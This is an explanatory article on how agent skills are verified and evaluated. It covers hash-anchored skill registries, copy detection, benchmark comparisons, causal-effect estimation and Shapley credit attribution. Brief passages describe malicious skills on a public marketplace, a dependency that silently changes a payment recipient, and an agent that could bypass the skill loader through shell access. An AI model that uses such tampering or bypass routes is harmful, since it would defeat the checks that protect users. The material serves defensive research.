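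2. **Anchoring.** SIGIL enters the approved skill, or only its hash, in a registry where nobody can alter an entry undetected. The entry also contains the skill's permissions, the audit report and a pointer to the previous version.
3. **Invocation.** The agent asks a separate program, the loader, for the skill. The loader fetches the approved text from the registry or compares the hash of a local copy with the registered one. It then checks the permissions and puts the text into the context.

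The model can choose which skill to request, but it can't skip the check, because the loader is outside its control. Each version has an ID computed with a hash function H from four items joined together:

skill ID = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ timestamp)

Any edit produces a new ID, but so does publishing the same text again. An investigator therefore has to compare the contents to tell whether two versions have the same wording. Agents can also request a skill by name, in which case the log should include the ID of the version the loader released.

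If the expense company kept expense-policy on its own server and registered only the hash, the loader would detect the 08:50 edit at 09:14 and refuse to load the skill. The agent would then have to stop or decide from the staff handbook. If IT had submitted the change for review, the 60-day text would have its own ID and a pointer to the 90-day version, giving an investigator the record they need. The auditors would probably still approve the change, because they look for malicious behaviour and the 60-day limit is wrong but not malicious.

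Shen and colleagues evaluated SIGIL on 1,079 public skills, 779 of which they labelled malicious and 300 benign. To test the loader, they altered 50 clean skills in five ways each. The loader blocked all 250 altered copies, which mainly confirms that the hash comparison works as designed. Reviewing altered skills is harder, and the audit rejected 95.1% of the same 250 copies when the researchers submitted them as new versions. Across all 1,079 skills, the audit missed 1.5% of the malicious ones and rejected 4.5% of the benign ones.

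The audit figures may not carry over to a real deployment. Six fixed tools with equal votes judged the 1,079 skills, rather than auditors with different reputations and methods. The researchers also used automated scanners to help label the skills, and some of the six tools are scanners, which could inflate the figures.

Loading a skill took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the registry. Nearly all of that was spent fetching the record, and the loader's own checks took under half a millisecond. Auditing takes more computation. Four of the six audit tools had measurable language-model use, averaging between 35,000 and 419,000 tokens per skill. Running all four would take about 675,000 tokens for every new version, even one that changes a single number. The old version also stays in use until the new one passes, so the agent would keep applying a wrong limit for a time after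 finance had corrected it.

SIGIL's guarantee depends on the loader being the only way for a skill to reach the model. Shen and colleagues assume the AI provider builds it this way. An agent with shell access might still open SKILL.md as an ordinary file, and then nothing would check the text.

### Changes outside the skill's folder

A skill can behave differently even if its folder hasn't changed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, describe a skill that pays an invoice through a second skill for bank transfers. The second skill updates itself and changes the recipient, while the first skill's folder and signature stay the same. SIGIL ties the loaded text to the approved text, but a skill may fetch a package or call a service after loading. In the expense case, the date script could download the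 newest version of a calendar library each time it runs.

Investigators can't easily list everything a skill relies on. Zhu and Wang searched the files of 549 public skills, 526 of which came with files besides SKILL.md. Only 21 of those named every such file by its exact path. Sixty-seven skills linked to locations outside their own folders, and none declared its dependencies in the metadata.

Zhu and Wang's system, ClosureBound, computes one hash over the skill, its helper skills, packages, tools and services, and the connections between them. It recomputes this hash just before an action such as a payment takes effect, and blocks the action or asks for new authorisation if anything has changed. ClosureBound gave the expected result in all 40 prepared test cases, but Zhu and Wang haven't tested it with live models. It also can't detect a change inside a remote service unless the service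 provides reliable evidence of its current version.

### SkillTrace: looking for copied skills

Hashes also can't reveal adapted copies, because changing one word produces a new hash. Someone could take expense-policy, reword it, publish it as receipt-rules and sign it with their own key. The signature would be valid even though the original author did most of the work.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillTrace*, compare two skills in three ways:

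- **Wording** covers descriptions, instructions and examples.
- **Implementation** covers scripts, commands and calls to other software.
- **Operation** covers when the skill applies, its steps and their order, and the tools and files that each step uses. A language model turns these into a graph once for each skill.

SkillTrace compares wording and implementation by dividing the number of distinct terms that both skills contain by the number that appear in either. It compares operation by measuring how well the two skills' graphs match. Independently written skills with the same function also resemble each other, so the researchers set a threshold for each comparison that only 5% of such pairs exceed. SkillTrace flags a pair if any score reaches its threshold.

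Suppose receipt-rules has new wording but keeps the date script (the scores are invented, but the thresholds are SkillTrace's):

| Comparison | Score | Threshold | Score ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.10 | 0.172 | 0.58 |
| Implementation | 0.50 | 0.139 | 3.60 |
| Operation | 0.60 | 0.406 | 1.48 |

SkillTrace would flag the pair at 3.60 and point to the shared code. Averaging the raw scores could have missed this match because of the new wording.

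The researchers tested SkillTrace on 820 pairs of originals and derivatives, many of which they had generated with language models, and 751 pairs without copying. A randomly chosen derivative pair scored higher than a randomly chosen independent pair 93.8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.938). SkillTrace flagged 88.3% of the derivatives, and 91.4% of the pairs it flagged were derivatives, which gives a combined F1 score of 0.898. The best comparison of whole packages reached 0.783. Detection depended on how the copier had changed the skill:

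| Type of pair | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Copy with new metadata | 100% |
| Copy that keeps the code but has new text | 100% |
| Copy that a language model rewrote completely | 78% |
| Copy converted to a different format | 72% |
| Independent skills with the same function | 10% |

False alarms would matter more in a marketplace, where most pairs of skills are independent. If 500 independently written skills checked expense receipts, a 10% false alarm rate would mean that about 50 of them were flagged as possible copies of expense-policy.

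Chen and colleagues also searched 36,446 public skills for pairs that shared enough terms in the whole package, the wording or the implementation. They did not use operation to select pairs, because independent skills with the same function often follow the same generic steps. Of the 204,386 candidate pairs, SkillTrace and a whole-package comparison both flagged 43,581, and SkillTrace alone flagged another 3,030. They then reviewed 200 pairs without knowing how SkillTrace had classified them. They report that the flagged pairs consistently contained reused material that a reviewer could inspect, but they give no error rate.

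A match between two skills is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove who wrote either one. Both may come from the same template or a third skill, or have the same author. The similarity scores for wording and code are the same in either direction, so they don't show who copied whom. Upload dates can help, but the original may have been private for months before someone else published a copy. Even clear evidence of copying doesn't show wrongdoing, because the licence may allow it. The lack of a match doesn't prove that a skill is original either, since more than a fifth of complete rewrites went undetected.

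### Harmful skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 harmful ones. Koi's *ClawHavoc* attributes 335 of them to what appears to be a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of harmful ones had risen to 824.

The skills' names were not a reliable way to tell which ones belonged together. The campaign's skills were presented as tools for many purposes, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's. Many others combined an ordinary name with a random ending. Koi grouped the skills because they worked in nearly identical ways, and comparing them required access to the contents of every skill.

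Users needed to know whether they had installed one of these skills. Koi published all 341 names but no hashes of the skill folders. The list includes "update" and "updater", names a company might easily have given its own skills. To tell the two apart, the company would need to know where its copy came from and what it contained at installation. It would then have to check its logs to see whether and when an agent had loaded the skill.

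OpenClaw has since standardized how it packages skills, so that identical bundles always produce the same hash. Each bundle contains the publisher's details and the version history, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal checks it at publication and every day afterward. OpenClaw calls this scanning "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in ordinary language may not match any known malware. The hash identifies a particular release from a particular publisher, so a company can use it to check its own installation. But the same skill uploaded from another account would have a different hash, so investigators looking for re-uploads would have to hash the skill's own files separately or compare their contents.

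## How much does adding a skill change what an agent does?

On one large benchmark, adding skills raised the share of tasks agents completed from 33.9% to 50.5%. On another, the average score rose by 0.3 percentage points. The effect depends heavily on the task, the skill and what the agent can already do, so a company has to test its own skill to know what it does.

### Running the same tasks with and without the skill

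In the basic experiment, researchers give an agent the same tasks with and without the skill. The model, harness, starting files and scoring stay the same, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the skill.

Results also differ by chance. Suppose the expense agent decides 70% of claims correctly whether or not it has the expense-policy skill. If the company runs a claim once with the skill and once without it, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that only one of the runs is right. When that happens, the skill is equally likely to seem helpful or harmful. To measure the skill's effect to within about 5 percentage points, the company would need roughly 650 runs in each condition, preferably spread over many claims.

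Repeating a run helps only if the runs are independent, and many harnesses carry notes from one session to the next. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every run in its main comparison a new session, working folder and memory store. The three planned conditions are no skill, a skill that a person picked for the task, and a library that the agent has to search. The gap between the second and third will show how much of a skill's benefit is lost because agents don't find it. The benchmark has only four tasks so far and no results.

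### SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench

The two main benchmarks measure different things. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) installs skills and lets the agent decide whether to open them. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a command that puts the whole skill into the context.

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 87, from eight fields | 980 programming tasks, ten for each of 98 public skills |
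| Source of the tasks | Contributors with relevant expertise | A language model, working from the skill's text |
| Combinations of model and harness | 18 | 4 |
| Runs per task in each condition | 3 | 1 |
| What the score measures | Share of runs that pass | Average share of checks passed |
| Score without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Score with skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

All 18 combinations in SkillsBench did better with skills, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering. Skills helped most when they supplied a procedure that agents didn't come up with themselves. For example, one task was to identify which river stations are at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised a statistical method and passed in 1.9% of runs. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method, they passed in 68.5%.

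Agents did worse on thirteen tasks when they had skills, but the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so that drop is a difference of four runs, which chance could easily produce.

The average gain probably overstates how much an ordinary skill would help, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. They also didn't run a control with irrelevant text of the same length, so they couldn't rule out that some of the gain came simply from adding text to the context. Most tasks come with several skills, and the results don't show how much each one contributed.

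Older SkillsBench figures aren't directly comparable with these. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the current version shares 79 tasks with an earlier 86-task version, and that some of the shared tasks have changed.

In SWE-Skills-Bench, 92 of the 98 skills had no statistically detectable effect, four helped and two did harm. The researchers averaged each skill's effect on each of its ten tasks over the four combinations and applied a sign-flip test to the ten results. If a skill has no effect, each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore recalculates the average for all 1,024 ways of assigning signs to the results. A skill counts as helpful or harmful if fewer than 5% of these averages are at least as far from zero as the real one.

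With 98 skills, this threshold could produce about five false alarms even if no skill had any effect, and the test flagged only six. A standard correction for 98 tests would require a probability below 0.0005. With ten tasks, the lowest probability the test can produce is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002, so no skill could have passed. The other 92 skills may still have had effects that the test didn't detect.

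The two largest effects are still hard to dismiss. A skill for viper, a library that handles configuration settings, raised the score by 17.7 points and helped with all four combinations. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. A skill on asynchronous programming lowered the score by about 17 points and hurt with all four.

Han, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the model and harness. With the same model, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and did harm in the other. But this is weak evidence, because skills with no effect would often show the same pattern by chance. A skill for vitest, a testing tool, is a more convincing example. GPT-5.4-mini installed the testing tools it needed in four of ten runs without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations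 of model and harness already installed them in at least nine of ten runs, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

Agents already passed about three quarters of the checks in SWE-Skills-Bench without skills, which left less room for improvement and may also explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) tested 226 skills with six combinations of agent and model, on tasks generated from each skill, and found that skills helped less as the underlying model got stronger. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test its skills again.

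### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

An agent can get the same score with and without a skill but work quite differently. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compare the two traces to find such differences. Their program works in five steps:

1. **Parsing.** It turns each trace into a list of events: reading, writing, running a command, searching or thinking.
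2. **Phases.** Fixed rules divide the events into orientation, implementation, validation, debugging and finalization. Orientation, for example, lasts until the agent first writes to a file. If the rules find no phases, the whole trace counts as implementation.
3. **Alignment.** The program matches phases of the same type in the two traces. Within matched phases, it pairs stretches of work in which the agent's written reasoning uses similar words.
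4. **Divergence records.** It makes a record wherever paired stretches differ, for example because the agent edited a different file or got a different result. It also records any file that the agent wrote to only in the run with the skill.
5. **Patterns of influence.** Five detectors check each record for a particular kind of influence. A record can receive several labels or none.

| Pattern | What the detector looks for | Classified as | Average per task |
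|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | A step from the skill that the agent omits without it | Constructive | 0.22 |
| Edge-case prompting | An extra check for a special case that the skill lists | Constructive | 3.80 |
| Redundant exploration | Extra work that leads to much the same result | Neutral | 0.86 |
| Surface anchoring | Text copied from the skill that doesn't fit the project | Destructive | 3.76 |
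| Concept bleed | Files or content that the task didn't ask for | Destructive | 2.02 |

Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, once with the skill and once without. The average pass rate rose by 0.3 points, and 45 tasks showed no change. The program found 696 divergences and 522 instances of the five patterns. They conclude that the skills substantially changed how the agent worked, even though its pass rate barely changed.

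The counts alone don't support that conclusion, because two runs without the skill would also diverge. The agent might read files in a different order or write an extra test. The study found an average of 14.2 divergences per task. If two runs without the skill typically produced 12, the skill would account for only about two. Measuring this baseline requires at least two runs in the same condition, and the study has only one run per condition. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for randomness in the model's output and that their comparison is not a formal causal estimate.

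The pattern labels are somewhat better evidence, since most of the detectors also check the skill's text. Surface anchoring, for example, requires a sequence of at least three words from the skill that appears only in the run with the skill. But a skill about shell scripts contains many common commands, and an agent could easily write one in one run and not in the next. A fair baseline would take two runs without the skill, label one as the run with the skill, and apply the same detectors.

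The labels are also a poor guide to whether the skill helped. The task with the largest gain, 18.2 points, had ten instances of surface anchoring, which counts as destructive. The only task that got worse lost 20 points, and none of its nine divergences received a label. On that task, the skill ended with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there instead of going on to test its work, as it did without the skill.

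### Failures in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*

Dong and colleagues looked for cases where a skill did harm. They compared a run using the audited skill with a reference run on the same task, using either no skill or a similar one. If only the reference run passed, they treated the audited skill as a possible cause of the other run's failure.

The tasks came from earlier versions of SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. The researchers added up to five similar public skills for each original one, giving up to 20,664 comparisons. They ran the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and found 665 candidate cases. They removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence and failures that probably came from a faulty test, and inspected the rest by hand. This left 307 cases: 125 failures and the 182 successful but inefficient runs described earlier.

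| What went wrong in the 125 failures | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent checked its work in a different software setup from the one used for scoring | 8 |
| The skill relied on software that didn't work in the task's environment | 5 |
| The agent spent too much of its budget on extra steps | 4 |
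| The skill's description gave a misleading idea of when to use it | 2 |

In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. It multiplied by 100 in the reference run but not in the audited run. In the costly runs, the most common problem was extra work, which accounted for 114 of the 182 cases, including 67 in which the agent tested or checked its work excessively. Longer text in the context accounted for another 46, and trouble with software dependencies for 22.

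Each pass or fail comes from a single run. If a skill had no effect and the agent passed 80% of the time, the audited run would still fail and the reference run pass in 16% of pairs by chance. To tell whether the skills caused more failures than they prevented, we would also need the number of pairs in which the audited run passed and the reference run failed.

In SWE-Skills-Bench, adding the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points in 118 pairs, but the published figures imply that it raised the score by at least 50 points in 122 others. The skills made almost no difference on average, so someone who looked only at the losses would think they were much more harmful than they were.

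Reading the traces helps link a failure to a skill when the error closely matches the skill. In SWE-Skills-Bench, one task told the agent to put four workflow files in a folder called `ci/`, but the skill's template used a different folder. The agent followed the template, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%. The same thing happened in two of the skill's other tasks. It is harder to blame a skill for a missing multiplication by 100, which an agent could easily forget without the skill. In 87 of the 125 failures, the reference run also had a different skill, so those comparisons suggest that one skill did worse than another, but not that the agent would have done better with no skill.

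The counts are therefore more useful for understanding how skills can go wrong than for estimating how often they do. Dong and colleagues also built a tool, SkillTriage, that automatically classifies failures by type. Its labels matched theirs in 111 of the 125 failures, but it starts from failures that someone has already attributed to the skill.

### Why runs that loaded a skill can't simply be compared with the rest

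A company can estimate a skill's effect without an experiment by comparing the success rates of logged runs that loaded the skill and runs that didn't, but the estimate can be badly wrong because agents load skills on particular kinds of task. If the expense agent opens expense-policy mainly for difficult claims, the runs that loaded it may contain more mistakes even if the skill prevents many.

SkillsBench provides a real experiment for checking such a comparison. The figures for runs that opened no skill are calculated from the published rates.

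| | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened a skill | 178 of 261 | 121 of 261 |
| Success in those runs | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| Success in runs that opened no skill | 55% | 12% |
| Apparent benefit of opening a skill | 9 points | 18 points |
| Measured benefit of installing the skills | 18.2 points | 4.1 points |

For Claude, the comparison within the logs gives only about half the measured benefit of installing the skills. For Gemini, it gives more than four times the measured benefit, although a gain of 4.1 points could be due to chance. This is probably because Claude tended to open skills on tasks it found hard, while Gemini opened them on tasks it was more likely to solve anyway.

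The company could compare only claims of similar size and type, but this would solve just part of the problem, because the log doesn't show what else led the agent to open the skill.

### Randomizing which runs have the skill

The company can solve this problem by having the harness randomly include expense-policy in the library or leave it out for each claim, and record which it did. The company then compares all claims where the skill was installed, including those where the agent never opened it, with all claims where it wasn't. It can run the test on old claims with known correct answers, so that no employee gets a worse decision because of it.

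Medical researchers use the same method, called intention-to-treat analysis, when some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. *Synthetic estimation for the complier average causal effect* (2019) contrasts it with an analysis based on the treatment people received.

Suppose the agent decides 50% of claims correctly without the skill and 56% with it installed, and opens it in 30% of the runs in which it is available. Installing the skill therefore raises success by 6 points on average. If the skill acts only through loading, it made no difference in the 70% of runs that never opened it, and the whole gain comes from the other 30%:

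effect among loading runs = (56% − 50%) / 0.30 = 20 points

With 1,000 claims in each group, the agent decides 500 correctly when the skill is unavailable and 560 when it is available. The 60 additional correct decisions must all come from the 300 runs that loaded the skill, which is 20 for every 100 of those runs. Because the claims were assigned to groups at random, about 30% of the claims in the other group would also have led the agent to load the skill, and the company doesn't need to know which ones.

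For Claude in SkillsBench, the same calculation gives 18.2 / 0.682, or about 27 points among the runs that opened a skill, while the comparison within the logs gave an estimate of 9 points.

Dividing by the loading rate also increases the uncertainty. With 1,000 claims per group, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point gain is about 4.4 points. For the effect among loading runs, the margin grows to almost 15 points, so the true effect could be from about 5 to 35 points. The calculation doesn't show what would happen if the company forced the agent to load the skill for every claim, because it provides no evidence about how loading would affect the other 70% of runs.

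### Why the skill's description can invalidate the calculation

Random availability serves as an instrumental variable, which *Inference for Instrumental Variables* (2016) defines as something that affects whether a subject receives a treatment but has no direct effect on the outcome. Randomization doesn't guarantee that there is no direct effect. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) warns that even a randomized trial may not meet all the conditions for an instrumental variable.

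Skills can easily violate the condition because installing one also adds its description to the prompt. The masking experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that descriptions alone can change what agents do.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of skill experiments, gives an extreme example in which the skills' descriptions improve every task and their instructions are useless. In that case, runs that open a skill do better than they would have if it weren't installed, even though opening it has no effect. The next table applies this to the expense agent, assuming that the description has the same effect on every run. In each row, installing the skill adds 6 points in total.

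| Effect of the description on every run | Gain that comes from loading | Effect among loading runs |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 9 points | 30 points |
| None | 6 points | 20 points |
| +3 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| +6 points | None | None |

The company can separate the two effects by adding a third condition, in which the agent sees the real description but finds only neutral text if it opens the skill. Comparing this condition with the no-skill condition shows the effect of the description, plus any effect of opening a file that doesn't help. Comparing it with the full skill shows what the instructions add. The test isn't perfect, because an agent that finds nothing useful may waste time looking elsewhere.

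If the company mainly wants to decide whether to install the skill, it doesn't need to separate these effects, because the 6-point gain includes all of them. Separating them matters when someone has to decide whether to rewrite the description or the instructions.

Treating "the runs that load the skill" as a fixed group is also a problem, because an agent may open a skill in one run and ignore it in the next run on the same claim. Patients may be more consistent about taking an assigned medicine. Cho and Park used the same random seed for their runs with and without skills, but according to the review, this doesn't settle how the two runs correspond, because the prompts differ and the agent can take a different path from the start.

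The review therefore defines a more precise target, the local invocation effect. To measure it, researchers stop the agent just before it opens the skill, then continue from that point both with and without the skill's text. The skill's description is in the context either way, so it can't account for the difference. SelSkill, described earlier, creates similar pairs to train a model. The two continuations can still differ by chance, so researchers would have to repeat each one and do this at many points. They also have to specify what the agent may do afterward. If it can ask for the skill again, many of the runs without the text will load it one step later, and the measured effect will shrink.

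## How can credit be divided among several skills or instructions?

If the expense company installs three skills and accuracy rises by 12 points, a with-and-without experiment doesn't show how many of those points each skill contributed. The usual way to divide the points is the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding each skill over every possible order of adding them. The shares always add up to the total gain, but they describe average performance over many tasks, and they depend on what the company measures and what it counts as a component.

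### Two skills that overlap or depend on each other

Suppose the company tests skills A and B on old claims with known correct answers. In one case, both skills contain the receipt limit, so the agent needs only one of them. In the other, A extracts the date from the receipt and B contains the limit, so the agent needs both. The table shows the share of claims decided correctly (all figures are invented).

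| Skills installed | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Only B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The simplest way to assign credit is to remove one skill at a time, which gives a leave-one-out score:

leave-one-out score = success with all skills − success with all skills except this one

If either skill is enough, both score 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. A company that deleted every skill with a score of zero would delete both and lose 0.3. If the agent needs both, each skill scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, for a total of 0.8, twice the actual gain. Testing each skill alone reverses these errors. Each skill scores 0.3 when either is enough, so the total is twice the actual gain, and each scores zero when the agent needs both.

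The Shapley value averages what each skill adds over both orders of adding the skills. If either skill alone is enough, A adds 0.3 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is 0.15. If the agent needs both, A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its share is 0.2. B gets the same share as A in each case, so the shares add up to the full gain, which is 0.3 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

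### The Shapley formula and its cost

For any number of components, the share of component i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of components.
- S is a combination of components that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of components in it. The sum Σ runs over all such combinations, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the agent's average score when it has only the components in S.
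- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what i adds to that combination.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

The Shapley value is a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. It is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total gain; components that always add the same amount get equal shares; a component that never changes the score gets nothing; and if one score is the sum of two others, each component's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

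Ten components make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each needs repeated runs. Every run helps to estimate all ten shares. If the agent succeeds about 70% of the time, 15 runs per combination would be enough to measure each share to within about 5 percentage points, but that is still more than 15,000 runs. Twenty components make over a million combinations, too many for most companies to run even once each.

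### SkillShapley: dividing credit inside one skill

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the formula to find out which instructions in a skill matter. They split the body of SKILL.md by hand into blocks, such as a decision rule or a code example, and treat each block as a component. To test a combination of blocks, they delete all the others and keep the remaining ones in their original order. They leave the metadata, scripts and reference files in place.

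They tested every combination of blocks in three skills from SkillsBench to get exact Shapley values for comparison. The skill for writing offer letters has 10 blocks (1,024 combinations), the one for repairing factory schedules has 9 (512), and the one for turning dialogue scripts into graphs has 11 (2,048). They scored each combination on three test instances, for a total of 10,752 results.

For longer skills they propose a sampling method with two stages:

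1. **Warm-up.** The method scores the skill with no blocks, with all blocks, with each block alone and with each block missing. For ten blocks, that makes 22 combinations. It then adds combinations of intermediate size, preferring those that differ by one block from many combinations it has already scored. Each such pair gives one measurement of what a block adds.
2. **Adaptive sampling.** The method groups these measurements by block and by the number of other blocks present. It then scores whichever combination would add most to the groups with few or widely varying measurements, giving extra weight to pairs in which the combination already scored did badly.

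Sampling stops when further combinations no longer reduce the uncertainty, or after 3n² combinations for n blocks (300 for ten blocks). The method averages each group, then averages those results for each block to get the block's share. In a pilot with ten blocks, 99 combinations gave 206 measurements, compared with 130 from sampling random orders.

On small budgets, these estimates were closer to the exact values than those of four other Shapley approximations. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues say the estimates are biased on small budgets, because the method deliberately samples more where results are uncertain. The method also fills empty groups with averages from other blocks. They recommend it for ranking blocks, not for reporting exact shares. It would save the most runs on long skills, where nobody can check its estimates against exact values.

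The exact Shapley values also distinguished between blocks better than leave-one-out scores and scores for single blocks, which produced many ties. The ties arose partly because three test instances allow only four possible success rates, so any difference between two combinations is a multiple of one third. Shapley values average hundreds of such differences and rarely tie, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

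The researchers therefore also ran a removal test. They ranked the blocks by each method, removed them from the top down, and recorded how fast success fell. It fell fastest with the Shapley ranking on all three tasks. However, each point on these curves is an average over every combination that lacks the removed blocks, and most of those combinations lack several other blocks too. Shapley values average over the same combinations, so the test favours them. The test doesn't show what would happen if someone deleted the top block from the complete skill.

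The published examples are still useful to someone editing a skill. In the scheduling skill, code for deciding when to consider another machine had a share of 0.1155. In the offer-letter skill, a sentence attributing a problem to spell-check, formatting changes or Word's file structure had a share of −0.0194. That is too close to zero to show that the sentence did harm, but it apparently did little good. The sentence explains the problem but gives no instructions for handling it.

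### Testing the shares on new tasks

*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) presents a similar system, SkillSV, and tests it on tasks not used to calculate the shares. The researchers removed units of a skill, such as list items or scripts, starting with the least valuable. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance averaged 0.026 higher with SkillSV's ranking than with a leave-one-out ranking, across four benchmarks and all stages of removal. The advantage is small but probably real, since its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

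They also planted overlapping and complementary pairs of instructions in artificial skills. Leave-one-out scoring gave the overlapping pair no credit and counted the complementary pair's gain twice, as in the invented cases above, while SkillSV recovered the planted values.

On real skills, they compared the sum of all the shares with the gain from the skill's content:

| Benchmark | Measured gain (points) | Sum of SkillSV shares | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
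|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 15.0 | 14.6 | −12.5 |
| OfficeQA | 19.8 | 18.8 | 87.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 50.0 | 47.9 | −50.0 |
| ALFWorld | 5.0 | 5.2 | −50.0 |

Shapley shares add up to the total by construction, so the match shows that the sampling worked, but it doesn't show whether SkillSV gave each unit the right share. The leave-one-out sums are also very noisy. For SpreadsheetBench, the 95% interval runs from −150 to +50 points.

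SkillSV also addresses a problem with deleting parts of a document. If a skill defines a variable in one place and uses it in another, deleting the definition leaves broken instructions, and the score then measures how well the agent copes with them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a step can get a large share of the credit simply because the rest of the workflow fails without it. SkillSV tests only combinations in which everything each unit depends on is also present.

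Under this restriction, the shares also depend on how the possible orders are weighted. Suppose expense-policy has a table of limits (X), an instruction that refers to the table (Y), and a worked example (Z) that also contains the limit. Either X or Z is enough to raise success by 0.3, and Y adds nothing. Because Y needs X, only three orders are possible: XYZ, XZY and ZXY. If they count equally, X gets 0.2 and Z gets 0.1. SkillSV's sampler instead picks at random among the units that can come next, so it produces ZXY half the time and, with the same agent results, gives X and Z 0.15 each.

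### When the components are whole skills

Few studies divide credit among whole skills. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) treats all the skills supplied for a task as one bundle, because its benchmarks don't allow an estimate of what each skill contributed.

Removing a whole skill also removes its description, which can change what else the agent opens. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, tested this effect by adding skills in Claude Code, using three Claude models and 312 pairs of skills that do the same job. Adding the similar skill lowered the share of runs that used the original one by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. The share of runs that used neither skill in the pair rose from 30.3% to 38.0%, so the similar skill didn't replace the original in every case.

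The credit for the added skill, which resembles the original, depends on what the researchers measure. Task completion rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but compliance with the requirements found only in the original skill fell by 5.6 points. One of these requirements banned committing changes in Git, the version control system. In one run, the agent opened the added skill, committed its work, and still completed the task. A company that calculated Shapley values from task completion alone would miss the drop in compliance.

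The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which skills could be added, but it assumes that a combination of skills has one score whatever order the agent reads them in, which is a problem when reading order affects the result. In Claude Code, reversing the order of two similar skills in the list changed use of the original by only 0.6 points. But when the same model opened the similar skill first, its compliance with requirements found only in the original was 9.4 points lower. Yan and colleagues confirmed that opening order matters by blocking the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill in randomly ordered runs, which raised compliance with those requirements by 9.1 points.

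The order can also matter when both texts are already in the context. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, wrote 16 pairs of skills, each pair for a single job, such as two sets of rules for commit messages, and tested them on seven models. Models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was alone in the context, but only 61% to 62% with both skills there. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed every rule unique to one skill and none of those unique to the other, although these rules didn't conflict. In these cases, GPT-4.1 followed the skill listed first 77% of the time, while Phi-4-mini did so only 3% of the time.

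A company that divides credit between two such skills therefore has to fix their order or average over the orders that occur in practice. Removing the conflict between the skills may work better. When Razmara and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 merge each pair into one file, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could be satisfied together.

### Measuring an interaction directly

For two skills, the interaction is the gain from having both minus the gains from having each alone:

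interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction effect between the two skills is −0.3 in the invented case where either skill is enough and +0.4 in the one where the agent needs both. The Shapley value splits this amount equally between the skills, so a company that sees only the shares can't tell whether the skills overlap or depend on each other.

In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured interactions among the eight skills an agent uses to manage its memory. They removed skills and compared the agent's answers to 314 questions about long conversations. A skill called `insert`, which stores new facts, contributed 8.4 points with the other seven skills present. After they removed a skill that records how facts are related, `insert` contributed only 1.8 points, so the interaction between the two skills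 is the difference of 6.6 points.

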